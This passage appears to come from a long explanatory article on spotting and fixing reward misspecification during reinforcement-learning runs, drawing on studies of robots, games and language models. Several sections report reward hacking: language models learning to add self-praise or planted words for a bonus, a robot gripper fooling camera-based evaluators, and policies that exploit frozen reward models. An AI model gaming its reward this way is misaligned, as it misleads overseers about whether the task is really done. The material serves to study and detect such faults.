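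The reward function can help show whether odd behaviour is a stage in learning or a fault. In the ball-throwing example, the agent loses 0.1 points for each time step and 10 points for a miss. If it throws the ball early while running and saves n steps, the throw raises its expected reward only if it misses less than n per cent of the time. A short throw that saves two steps must therefore succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. In principle, the agent could start with very short throws and gradually throw from further away, but it would need great accuracy from the start. Without the penalty for each step, it would gain nothing by throwing the ball early instead of carrying it.

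A person can learn more by comparing clips from several points in training. If the agent releases the ball further from the target in each later clip, it is probably learning to throw. If the release point and the return have both stopped changing, a fault or a local optimum is more likely. A designer who is still unsure can save the policy and train two copies, one with the edit and one without. This uses more computing, but if the copy without the edit starts throwing, the designer can discard the edit and lose nothing else.

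### What the video leaves out

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared automated reward designers and also tested what people can see. Two of its authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies on 22 simulated tasks, without knowing which method had produced each policy. They scored each clip for completion (whether the agent achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected).

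The two raters agreed more on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). This matters for the ball-carrying agent because only the naturalness score could reveal the missing reward term. The agent would get full marks for completion, since the ball reaches the target. The raters scored 75 clips high on completion, and 11 of those low on naturalness.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also compares the completion ratings with the benchmarks' own scores, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

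| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (a robot arm caring for a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

On Assistax, the raters were too generous. They could see the robot arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target, and video does not show force. One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

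The correlation on HumanoidBench was low for a different reason. The raters could see that the humanoids were flailing, but the reference reward gave credit for moving forward. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of that reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. So on this benchmark people detected a misspecified reward from video alone, as live evaluation requires.

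The study is small, with only 24 clips scored by both raters for completion and 17 for naturalness, and the Assistax correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 0.76. The clips also cover a range of scores rather than successive stages of a run, so the ratings show which faults video can reveal but not how early in a run they become visible.

Hidden faults are a greater danger when human judgements serve as the reward, because training then rewards whatever looks right on camera. For example, the robot that placed its gripper between the camera and the object fooled its evaluators because they could not judge depth. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. A written reward does not depend on the camera, so training on one does not encourage such illusions, though a fault can still happen to be out of view.

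### Faults that begin late

A person can't detect even an obvious fault before it appears in the run. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of varying ability on nine misspecified rewards in four environments. They also measured the true reward, which scored what the designer wanted. The more capable agents often earned more of the misspecified reward and less of the true one.

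With four of the nine rewards, agents above a certain network size switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward fell sharply. In a traffic simulation, for example, the misspecified reward measured average speed, but the real aim was short journeys. Agents with larger networks learned to keep the cars they controlled waiting on the slip road, which kept the main road moving fast but made the average journey longer.

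These jumps appeared between separately trained agents of different sizes, so they do not show that behaviour changes suddenly within a run. They are a more direct warning to designers who test a reward on a small agent before training a large one. But Pan and colleagues also varied training time in an Atari game, where more training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The misspecified and true rewards were also more closely correlated early in training than late. Early behaviour can therefore look fine because the agent is not yet good enough for the difference between the two rewards to matter.

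Merel and colleagues similarly noticed that their humanoid's policies from partway through training scored fewer points but could look more human, because they were less hurried. With more training, the humanoid moved faster and more extremely to earn more reward. This observation was informal, but it suggests that approval of an agent's style halfway through a run is weak evidence of its style at the end.

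Two studies from 2026 measured when reward hacking begins within a run. Both used language models, whose outputs a program can check for a known shortcut at every training step. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow instructions or answer health questions. A larger language model scored its answers against written criteria. The researchers then planted a fault in the reward:

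$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here r_clean is the ordinary score, and b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as a particular word or praise of itself, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded r_clean separately so they could see when the two scores diverged. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average gap between the scores and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

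| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings and similar phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| A particular layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The bonus was the same size in every run, but the latest hacking began after seven times as many training steps as the earliest. Someone who checked only the first 100 steps would have caught two of the six faults. Hacking never appeared in two other runs, one with blessings in the instruction task and one with a layout in the health task, perhaps because the model hardly ever produced these features by chance.

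The last column helps to explain the timing. It measures how closely the feature (B) went with good answers (T) during the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid \text{not } T)\big)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. Training reinforces the feature along with the good answers, so the model finds the bonus early. Hacking tended to begin later in runs with lower ratios, and it began last in the two self-praise runs, which had by far the lowest. If the same holds for other agents, the ball-carrying fault should appear early, because nearly all of a beginner's successful episodes involve carrying the ball. The pattern is tentative, though, because it comes from only six runs of one small model.

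Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 per cent within the next 100 steps. In the sixth, the shortcut was the layout, which was hard for the model to produce. The share of top-scoring answers that used it took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

The start of hacking is also hard to predict from one run to the next. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems with a loophole in the grading. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. Models that exploited it more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the learning rate all shifted the onset.

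Even with identical settings, hacking began at different steps. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset from five runs to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the error averaged 23.5 per cent. Suppose a designer sees hacking begin at step 200, changes the reward and restarts. If the new run shows no hacking by step 220, the designer can't conclude that the change worked, because another run with the old reward might also have shown none by then.

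Deng and colleagues did better with a simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, which predicted the median onset for new settings with an error of 11.3 per cent. A person could use such a forecast to decide when to start watching closely. But the simulator needs examples of the hacking and a program that detects it, so it can't forecast a fault that nobody has seen.

How many clips a person watches also affects when they notice a fault. If the fault occurs in a fraction f of episodes and the person watches n episodes at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

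$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A person who watches ten randomly chosen clips has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 5 per cent of episodes, and would need 59 clips to raise that chance to 95 per cent. ITERS, the system that learned penalties from marked behaviour, showed people the ten highest-scoring episodes instead of a random sample. That is sensible for catching reward hacking, which by definition scores highly, but less useful for noticing an agent that occasionally tries the right behaviour and fails, since those attempts score badly.

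### How people judge an agent that is still learning

A person who sees the fault may still judge it differently depending on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues, whose COACH algorithm treats praise as a sign of improvement, tested this online. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants first learned that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

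The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. For two episodes it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the alright route. After each step, participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of the third episode, which was the same for everyone:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Average feedback | Median feedback |
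|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. Individual answers varied a lot. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant, but both differed clearly from the "bad" group.

People evaluating an agent during training may overlook a fault because the agent is usually improving as they watch. Someone who has watched an agent drop the ball for an hour may be pleased when it first carries the ball to the target, even if it was supposed to throw it. They may object only much later, when the agent has stopped improving and has practiced running a lot and throwing very little. A person who sees only the finished policy has no earlier behavior to compare it with.

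People may also use feedback to express something that the learning algorithm can't interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could send positive or negative feedback, either in general or about a particular object, but were told that they could not give Sophie instructions.

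Even so, 15 of the 18 participants gave positive feedback about a bowl or baking tray that was still empty on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions includes leaving it there, so the feedback makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. But the algorithm treated all feedback as a reward for what Sophie had just done. Similarly, someone might praise the ball-carrying agent as it turns to face the target, hoping that it will throw. If the agent is walking at the time, the praise makes walking more likely.

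On average, 69.8 per cent of the feedback was positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also suggest that people may have stopped criticising because Sophie did not visibly react. Either way, counting objections would underestimate how much of her behaviour people disliked.

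Thomaz and colleagues found that feedback increased over the first three quarters of a session, where they had expected a decline, apparently because participants realised that it was working. Many participants also stopped giving feedback about particular objects once they saw that it had no special effect. A change in the amount or type of feedback may therefore reflect what the trainer has learned about the system and have little to do with the agent's behaviour.

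*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists context independence, precision and lack of bias among seven qualities of good feedback. The virtual-dog ratings were not context independent, and Sophie's trainers were clearly biased towards praise. Someone who edits a written reward function avoids part of the difficulty, because the algorithm doesn't have to interpret their reactions. But they still have to decide when a behaviour is bad enough to correct, and their threshold may shift as the agent improves.

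### Making faults easier to see

When the video doesn't show an important quantity, the simplest remedy is to display it alongside. A readout of contact force would have immediately exposed the fault in the Assistax policy, and a humanoid's speed is easier to read from a number than to judge from its gait. BIRD recommends giving such measurements to the vision-language models that judge policies. Its best method without access to benchmark scores does this, but it also changes several other things, so the benefit of the measurements alone is unknown. The designer also has to guess which quantities to display, which means partly anticipating the fault.

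Extra camera views require less foresight. A second camera to the side would have shown the gap between the robot's gripper and the object, even if the designer hadn't expected that problem. In the BIRD study, a vision-language model scored clips whose camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at the clips themselves, and they rendered them again. Using such a model in place of a person would not have solved the problem. On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings were off by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

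Written criteria help people to apply the same standard throughout a run. In the language-model study with planted faults, five authors labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the start of hacking, in random order and without knowing which period each came from. They used three written levels: the shortcut is absent, present but weak, or established as a stable strategy. Their agreement was 0.897 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For every answer, at least three of the five chose the same label. BIRD's two raters, who judged video instead of text and used less specific scales, reached 0.74 on the same measure for completion and 0.57 for naturalness.

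However, the five annotators knew which shortcut to look for and had practised on examples. A designer who can describe a fault that precisely may be able to penalise it directly in the reward. Written levels are therefore most useful for checking whether a known fault is growing, shrinking or coming back after an edit. To find new faults, people also need an open question such as BIRD's naturalness rating, even though they will agree less on the answers.

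Comparing early behaviour with late behaviour can expose a fault even when the observer has no description of it. Wang and colleagues point out that an answer may read well on its own, but the drift towards a shortcut is obvious when that answer is compared with one from an earlier step. They tested this with programs that saw the answers but not the planted bonus. Two versions of a monitor that examined answers from 16 steps, one step at a time, each missed three of the six faults. A language-model agent that compared different stages of training found all six, and its estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average. A person could do something similar with saved clips if they ask what has changed as well as whether the agent has improved.

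Using several judges reduces the effect of one person's mood or expectations. In the game experiments with 50 trainers, combining reward models by voting gave better results than using individual models. Asking judges how sure they are seems less useful. BIRD's high-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark scores, but its low-confidence ratings were slightly closer than its medium-confidence ones, and the differences were too small to be clear. Extra judges can't correct a blind spot they all share. If five people watch the same distant video of the Assistax arm, none of them can see how hard it is pressing.

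## Whether a corrected run is as good as a fresh one

A policy trained through several versions of a reward function may behave well even though the final version could not have taught it to. The earlier versions taught it to avoid the bad behaviour, so that behaviour no longer occurs in training and the final version is never tested on it. The designer can then easily assume that the final version alone produced the good policy.

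### Removing the line after the agent has learned to throw

Suppose the designer notices early that the agent is carrying the ball and sets the penalty for crossing the line at c = 7. A run now earns −1 and a beginner's throw earns 0, so the agent practises throwing until it hits 95 per cent of the time and earns 9. The designer then removes the penalty, perhaps because it no longer seems to have any effect. The agent keeps throwing, since a run would earn only 6. But the reward function is now the original one, and a new policy trained on it would probably learn to run, as the first one did.

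If the penalty is lowered to 3, two new policies trained with different random seeds could behave differently, while the corrected policy keeps throwing. A new agent whose runs reach the target in a fraction s of attempts earns 10s − 7 from running and 10p − 0.5 from throwing, where p is its hit rate, so it prefers running when s exceeds p by more than 0.65. It settles on running if it learns to carry the ball reliably while its hit rate is still low, and on throwing if its hit rate passes 0.35 first.

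In these examples throwing still has the highest return, and the new policy merely fails to find it. The situation is worse if the target is so far away that even a skilled thrower hits it at most 60 per cent of the time. A skilled thrower then earns 5.5 and, once the penalty is gone, a runner earns 6, so the final reward is misspecified. The thrower may still take a long time to switch, because it hardly ever runs. In a simple policy with one preference for running and one for throwing, training shifts the policy towards running at a rate proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of episodes in which it runs. At q = 0.001 the shift is about 250 times slower than at q = 0.5. The designer could end the run well before the policy switched, and training it for longer later might make it run again.

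### The relearning test

A designer can test a reward by itself by freezing it and training a new, randomly initialised policy on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) applied this relearning test to reward models trained on comparisons. They call the policy that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips, and they call the new policy the relearner.

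McKinney and colleagues' main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body should run forward fast without using too much effort. A program stood in for the human judge and made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. It picked the better clip with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the task's true reward, so it sometimes picked the worse one. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (one million in all) to 160,000 (eight million in all). For each setting, they learned a reward ten times and trained five new policies on each result, for a total of 50 relearners.

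With more training between rounds, the sampler's true return rose but the relearners' fell. A designer who judged the settings by the sampler alone would have picked the one whose reward worked worst for training the relearners.

McKinney and colleagues examined the clips to find the reason. In a run with eight million steps, the sampler improved so much between rounds that nearly all the compared clips showed good running. In a run with one million steps, the clips ranged from bad to good. The researchers suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good clips fits good running closely but learns little about how to reach it. A randomly initialised policy starts far from good running, so the reward model guides it poorly from the beginning. They did not test this hypothesis by rebalancing the clips, but it fits the ball example. Someone who compares only good throws with slightly better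 ones gives the reward model no evidence that dropping the ball is worse than picking it up.

The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid world, where extra training of the sampler did no clear damage and the relearners did slightly better than their samplers. HalfCheetah is a simple task whose true reward is close to a weighted sum of the observed quantities, so these experiments show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how common it is.

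### Why averaging several reward models helped

McKinney and colleagues' other experiment shows more directly what goes wrong where nobody has compared any behaviour. The agent moved around a closed 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons included little behaviour from the outer room, and the reward model could assign almost any value to the cells there.

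With a single neural network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network had given a few unvisited cells more reward than any cell in the inner room, and a policy that maximised the learned reward went to those cells. When the researchers averaged five networks, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so their performance would not have revealed the difference.

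Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n networks has an error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The largest error matters most, because training drives the policy towards it. Among 200 unvisited cells with independent, normally distributed errors, the largest would typically be about 2.7σ for one network and 1.2σ for the average of five. Real networks make similar errors in neighbouring cells and share some errors with each other, so the actual gain from averaging will differ. Averaging also can't supply a missing judgement. If all five networks were trained only on successful throws, they may all rate running as fine.

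### Frozen rewards in Atari games and in later work

McKinney and colleagues took the test from a shorter experiment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In that experiment, agents learned nine games from an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it.

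The new agents had the advantage of a complete reward model from the start, but they did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing one. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Unlike the Pong agent that rallied forever, which had learned only from early comparisons, these agents used reward models that had received comparisons throughout a successful run. But those comparisons covered the situations that the original agent happened to reach, and the new agents explored others.

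When feedback is live, a judge can mark down reward hacking as soon as it becomes common in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only after they froze the feedback, although some live runs also had periods when the predicted reward rose while the score fell. Their result supports using live evaluation to train a policy, but it is evidence against trusting the learned reward after the evaluation ends.

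Rewards that combine a written formula with a learned correction have since done better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the 2023 result and ran the same test on their repaired rewards, using new random seeds. In the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks, the new policies performed almost as well as possible. One reason may be that their method resets the policy after every correction, so the reward has to guide a policy that hasn't adapted to it. In the insulin task, however, performance fell when the new policy trained for far more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. They advise training for the same number of steps in both cases. That is sensible for anyone who has to use the reward as it is, but the repaired reward still contained a fault that longer training could expose.

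### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The relearning test evaluates the reward, but a designer also needs to know whether the corrected policy is as good as a new one would have been. The largest comparison of this kind comes from OpenAI. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. Its single run began on 30 June 2018 and lasted about ten months, with 180 days of actual training. By the time of that match, it had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

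The team changed something important about every two weeks and continued with the same policy each time, using a set of techniques they call surgery. The basic rule is that the altered network must behave exactly as the old one did. If W is the table of weights that reads the agent's observations, and the team adds new observations, the enlarged table is

$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

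The zeros make the network ignore the new observations at first, and training then raises the weights if the information is useful. After a surgery, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours to let the optimiser's running averages settle before any weights changed. They introduced new actions in a small share of games and slowly raised that share. When they skipped this step for an action that brings a dead hero back into play, the agent used the action badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it.

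Most of these changes did not involve the reward:

| What changed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The game | New versions of Dota 2, more heroes and items |
| Observations and actions | Timers for events in the game, control over bringing back a dead hero |
| The network | A main layer of twice the size, which raised the total from 44 to 157 million weights |
| Training settings | The learning rate, and how far ahead the agent counts future rewards |
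| The reward | Small adjustments to weights, a penalty for leaving an assigned area, more sharing of reward within the team |

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function at the start, from their knowledge of the game, and say it needed only minor adjustments afterwards. So although OpenAI Five is good evidence that a policy can survive a long series of changes to its environment and network, it is much weaker evidence about repairing a misspecified reward.

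One of the changes to the reward may have been unnecessary. The team noticed that all five heroes liked to stay together on one of the map's three main paths, which paid off quickly but gave up the resources on the other two. They assigned heroes to paths at random and subtracted 0.15 points for every second a hero spent on the wrong one. A later comparison, with and without the assignments, found little benefit from them. When a run continues after every edit, an unneeded term can stay in the reward for months, because nobody trains the policy that would have done well without it.

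In May 2019 the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch using the final version of the whole setup. After two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original computation, Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower standard.

At least some of the surgery was useful, because Rerun's settings came out of ten months of trial and error on the continuing run. Nobody could have started Rerun in 2018. The team roughly estimated that training from scratch after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months, and on the same assumption it would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days. One continuing run followed by one fresh run took about a year and used 920 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues admit that they would have made fewer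 changes if each had meant starting again.

Rerun's win does not prove that surgery damaged OpenAI Five's policy. Rerun had the large network from the start and a tidier training schedule, while OpenAI Five went through many experimental settings, some of which the team reversed.

Rerun also ran into a problem that the original had avoided. Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, so the enemy can take it. When it was available from the start, new agents could get steadily worse as they began to use it, and they kept improving once the team banned it. The researchers think OpenAI Five avoided this because it received the item only after they had raised the sharing of reward between heroes to its maximum. So the order of the changes had let the original agent learn to handle a setting that a new agent could not.

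### Continuing from a policy that has exploited the old reward

OpenAI Five's reward was sound from early on. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared continuing with restarting when the reward was faulty and improved over time. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and a much larger reward model played the part of the human judge. In each of four rounds, they collected judgements on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy on it. They started the policy for each round in one of three ways: from the original base model, from the policy that the last round had produced, or from a blend of the last round's starting and final weights:

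$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{previous start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{previous end}}$$

Restarting from the base model each round was the most reliable method. Policies that just continued training learned to exploit the reward model early and never recovered. The judge's average score for them was still no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies that restarted, with preference data combined in the same way, improved in every round. Blending gave steady progress on average, but it did not catch up with restarting and did not fix the runs that had exploited the reward most heavily.

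Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long training the policy gives nearly the same answers every time, so it rarely tries anything that the corrected reward could reinforce. The ball-carrying agent has the same difficulty when it runs in every episode. However, a language model loses less progress in a restart than a robot does, because the base model could already write, while a robot policy with random weights has to learn to stand up again. The experiment also used a small model and simulated judgements.

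### Loss of plasticity

Even a policy that still explores may have become slower to learn. This decline in a network's ability to learn after long training is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it acquires new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, first measured this effect on images. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. It reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better, and sometimes worse, than a linear model (one with no hidden layers). In another experiment they taught a network 100 kinds of object, five at a time, and compared it at each stage with a new network trained on the same images. The continuing network was ahead at first, fell behind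 after 40 kinds and finished with 5 per cent lower accuracy.

They then trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk with PPO, the algorithm also used to train OpenAI Five. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the ant walked well until the first change and did worse after each one. It failed even when the friction stayed the same. Its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. In its network, most units had stopped responding, the remaining units had become more alike, and the weights had kept growing.

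Dohare and colleagues found two remedies that worked well for the ant. One is a penalty on large weights. The other is continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every step. It worked best with a slight weight penalty. Some popular training techniques, including the standard Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

*AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, so researchers have to infer plasticity from performance. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory that links the loss to constant change in what the network has to learn, and proposes a remedy called sample weight decay. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve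 plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but in the noisiest of the hard settings, the main problem was unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also found the loss was greatest early in training. If that holds more widely, a designer who edits the reward a tenth of the way through a run can't assume the network is still as adaptable as a new one.

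None of these experiments changed the reward partway through training. The ant on a changing floor comes closest, because it also has to replace behavior that used to earn reward. However, the robot-arm policies of Freitag and colleagues adapted well to one large planned change of reward. Loss of plasticity is therefore a stronger reason to be wary of many edits over a long run than to avoid a single edit.

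A designer can also keep only part of the learner. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes a controller that first learned to race a car and then had to learn to return a car to a safe state without leaving its lane. The researchers kept the racing policy but replaced the network that estimated future rewards, because its estimates were for racing. They also made the car's actions more random so that the policy would not simply repeat its racing habits. The standard deviation was set to about 0.61, compared with 0.37 at the start of racing. The controller then trained for another 50 million steps on the new reward. For the ball-carrying agent, the equivalent would be to keep its grip and balance, discard the old value estimates and make its choice between running and throwing more random for a while.

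### When the reward does not have to be reusable

A designer who needs only one working policy can object that the relearning test is irrelevant. If the robot throws the ball from behind the line every time, it doesn't matter whether another robot could have learned to do so from the same reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably in its exact training environment. They say the method has then learned a policy from people's preferences, and the reward was only an aid to training.

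The reply fails once someone trains on the reward again, whether with a new robot, a larger network or a better algorithm. It can also fail if the same policy is trained for longer, because the policy may slowly find the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. The reply also depends on the surroundings staying the same. If a low ceiling makes throwing impossible and the policy continues to learn, the reward will determine what it does instead, and nobody has checked what that would be.

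The best response to a fault depends on when it appears and what the designer wants to keep. Stopping and restarting is better when faults show early or when the policy has already exploited the old reward heavily. It also tests the final reward without a separate run. Editing the reward and continuing is better when a run is long, faults show late and the correction builds on what the policy can already do. It suits a project like OpenAI Five, whose setting keeps changing. Finishing the run and then revising the reward makes sense when runs are cheap, when nobody is free to watch, or when the fault appears only at the end.

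### Correcting live and then confirming

A designer who wants both the speed of live correction and a reward that works alone can combine the two:

1. Correct the reward during the run, keeping a record of every version and a saved copy of the policy from before each edit.
2. When the behaviour is right, freeze the reward and all the training settings.
3. Train several new policies from random weights, for at least as long as anyone is likely to train on this reward later.
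4. Judge their behaviour directly, by watching them or with a separate measure of success. The frozen reward can't serve as the judge, because in the Atari experiments it rose while the real score fell.
5. If the new policies misbehave, add their behaviour to the evidence, correct the reward and repeat the test.

Training one new policy is not enough to test a reward. Almost half of the relearners in the two-room task failed with a single reward network, so a bad reward would have passed a one-policy test about half the time. If each new policy has an even chance of failing, five will all succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. A fault that affects one policy in five would still go undetected in a test of five about a third of the time.

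When a new policy fails, comparing its return under the frozen reward with the corrected policy's return helps to show why. Suppose the designer has removed the line penalty and the new policy runs, which earns 6. If the corrected policy's throws earn 9, the reward already ranks throwing higher, and the new policy needs help with exploration. If the throws earn only 5.5, the reward ranks running higher and needs correcting. This comparison requires the corrected policy, which is a good reason to keep it.

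Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works with one learning algorithm may fail with another, so a pass applies only to the algorithm used in the test. Someone who plans to switch algorithms should run the test with the new one.

Training several new policies takes more computation, but the designer can use one of them if it turns out better than the corrected policy, as Rerun did.

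## Whether live correction works for large language models

The relearning test requires training new policies from random weights. This is impractical for a large language model, which would have to repeat its initial training on a huge collection of text before reinforcement learning could start. When the reward changes, developers instead return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeat only the reinforcement learning. Even that can occupy several expensive processors for days, so noticing a fault early still saves a lot of time and money.

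Live correction is difficult for large language models because they write far more than anyone can read. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a family of language models that make slides and interactive web pages for lessons. In one stage of training, a model wrote 64 pages in each of 250 rounds, or 16,000 in all. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 267 hours, whereas an automated scorer took about 55 seconds to score 64 pages from the smaller model. People can therefore judge only a sample, and programs supply nearly all the reward.

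The faults are also harder to recognise. Anyone can see an agent carry a ball over a line, but a false or flattering answer may look much like a good one. A rater has to read a long story to check an answer about it.

### How human judgements reach the model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies preference learning to pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can collect new rounds of comparisons as the model changes, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots. If the reward stays fixed between rounds, a fault that begins just after one round can grow until the next.

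Staff can also read samples from checkpoints. This can reveal a fault that no measurement covers, but they then have to work out which part of the reward caused it. Once a model is in use, its users also provide evidence when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, complain, or keep or delete the code it wrote. Their judgements cost the developer very little and come from real tasks, but they arrive only after users have run into the fault.

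### CogEvol's unplayable games

The CogEvol team trained a small model to write interactive pages in several successive runs. Vision-language models scored screenshots of each page for appearance and content. Games were the weakest type of page, so in the third run the team made them a third of the training material. The game score then fell by 12.1 points, while scores rose for the other page types the team had given extra weight.

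The first run had included few games and left the game score unchanged, so extra practice seemed to be making the games worse. The team traced the problem to the reward, which judged only still images, so a game with an attractive opening screen could score well even if its start button didn't work.

The team added a program that opens each page in a browser, operates its buttons and sliders, and records whether anything changes. Many simulations move by themselves, so the program first records what the page draws without input, then counts only new kinds of drawing as a response. This interactivity check has a weight of 0.3 out of a total of 1.2, so a beautiful page on which nothing worked could still have scored 0.75 out of 1. The team therefore added a rule that gives such a page zero.

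They retrained from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule, changing only the reward. This time the game score rose by 5.8 points, and the score for all interactive pages went from 54.2 to 61.7. Because they restarted instead of editing the reward and continuing, extra training can't explain the improvement. However, they seem to have done only one run with each reward.

The new check also showed a steeper decline in the games of a larger model that had already trained on the old reward. The screenshot judges measured a drop of 9.7 points, but with the interactivity check the drop was 36 points, to 18.8 out of 100. Its average score hid much of this decline because the model had the family's highest scores for code exercises and structured lessons.

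In this case, the team noticed the problem from an automated score and responded between runs. A person who tried the games would probably have noticed it sooner. When the team tested pages by hand, 6 of 24 from a model trained on the old reward were unusable, compared with 3 of 30 from the final model. The two rounds used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. But if one page in four is unusable, as in the first round, someone who tries ten has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't work. Someone who looked only at screenshots would have missed the fault, just as viewers of robot videos could not see how hard an arm was pressing.

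The testers also found pages that mixed languages, both before and after the change. No part of the reward covered this, so training did little to correct it.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

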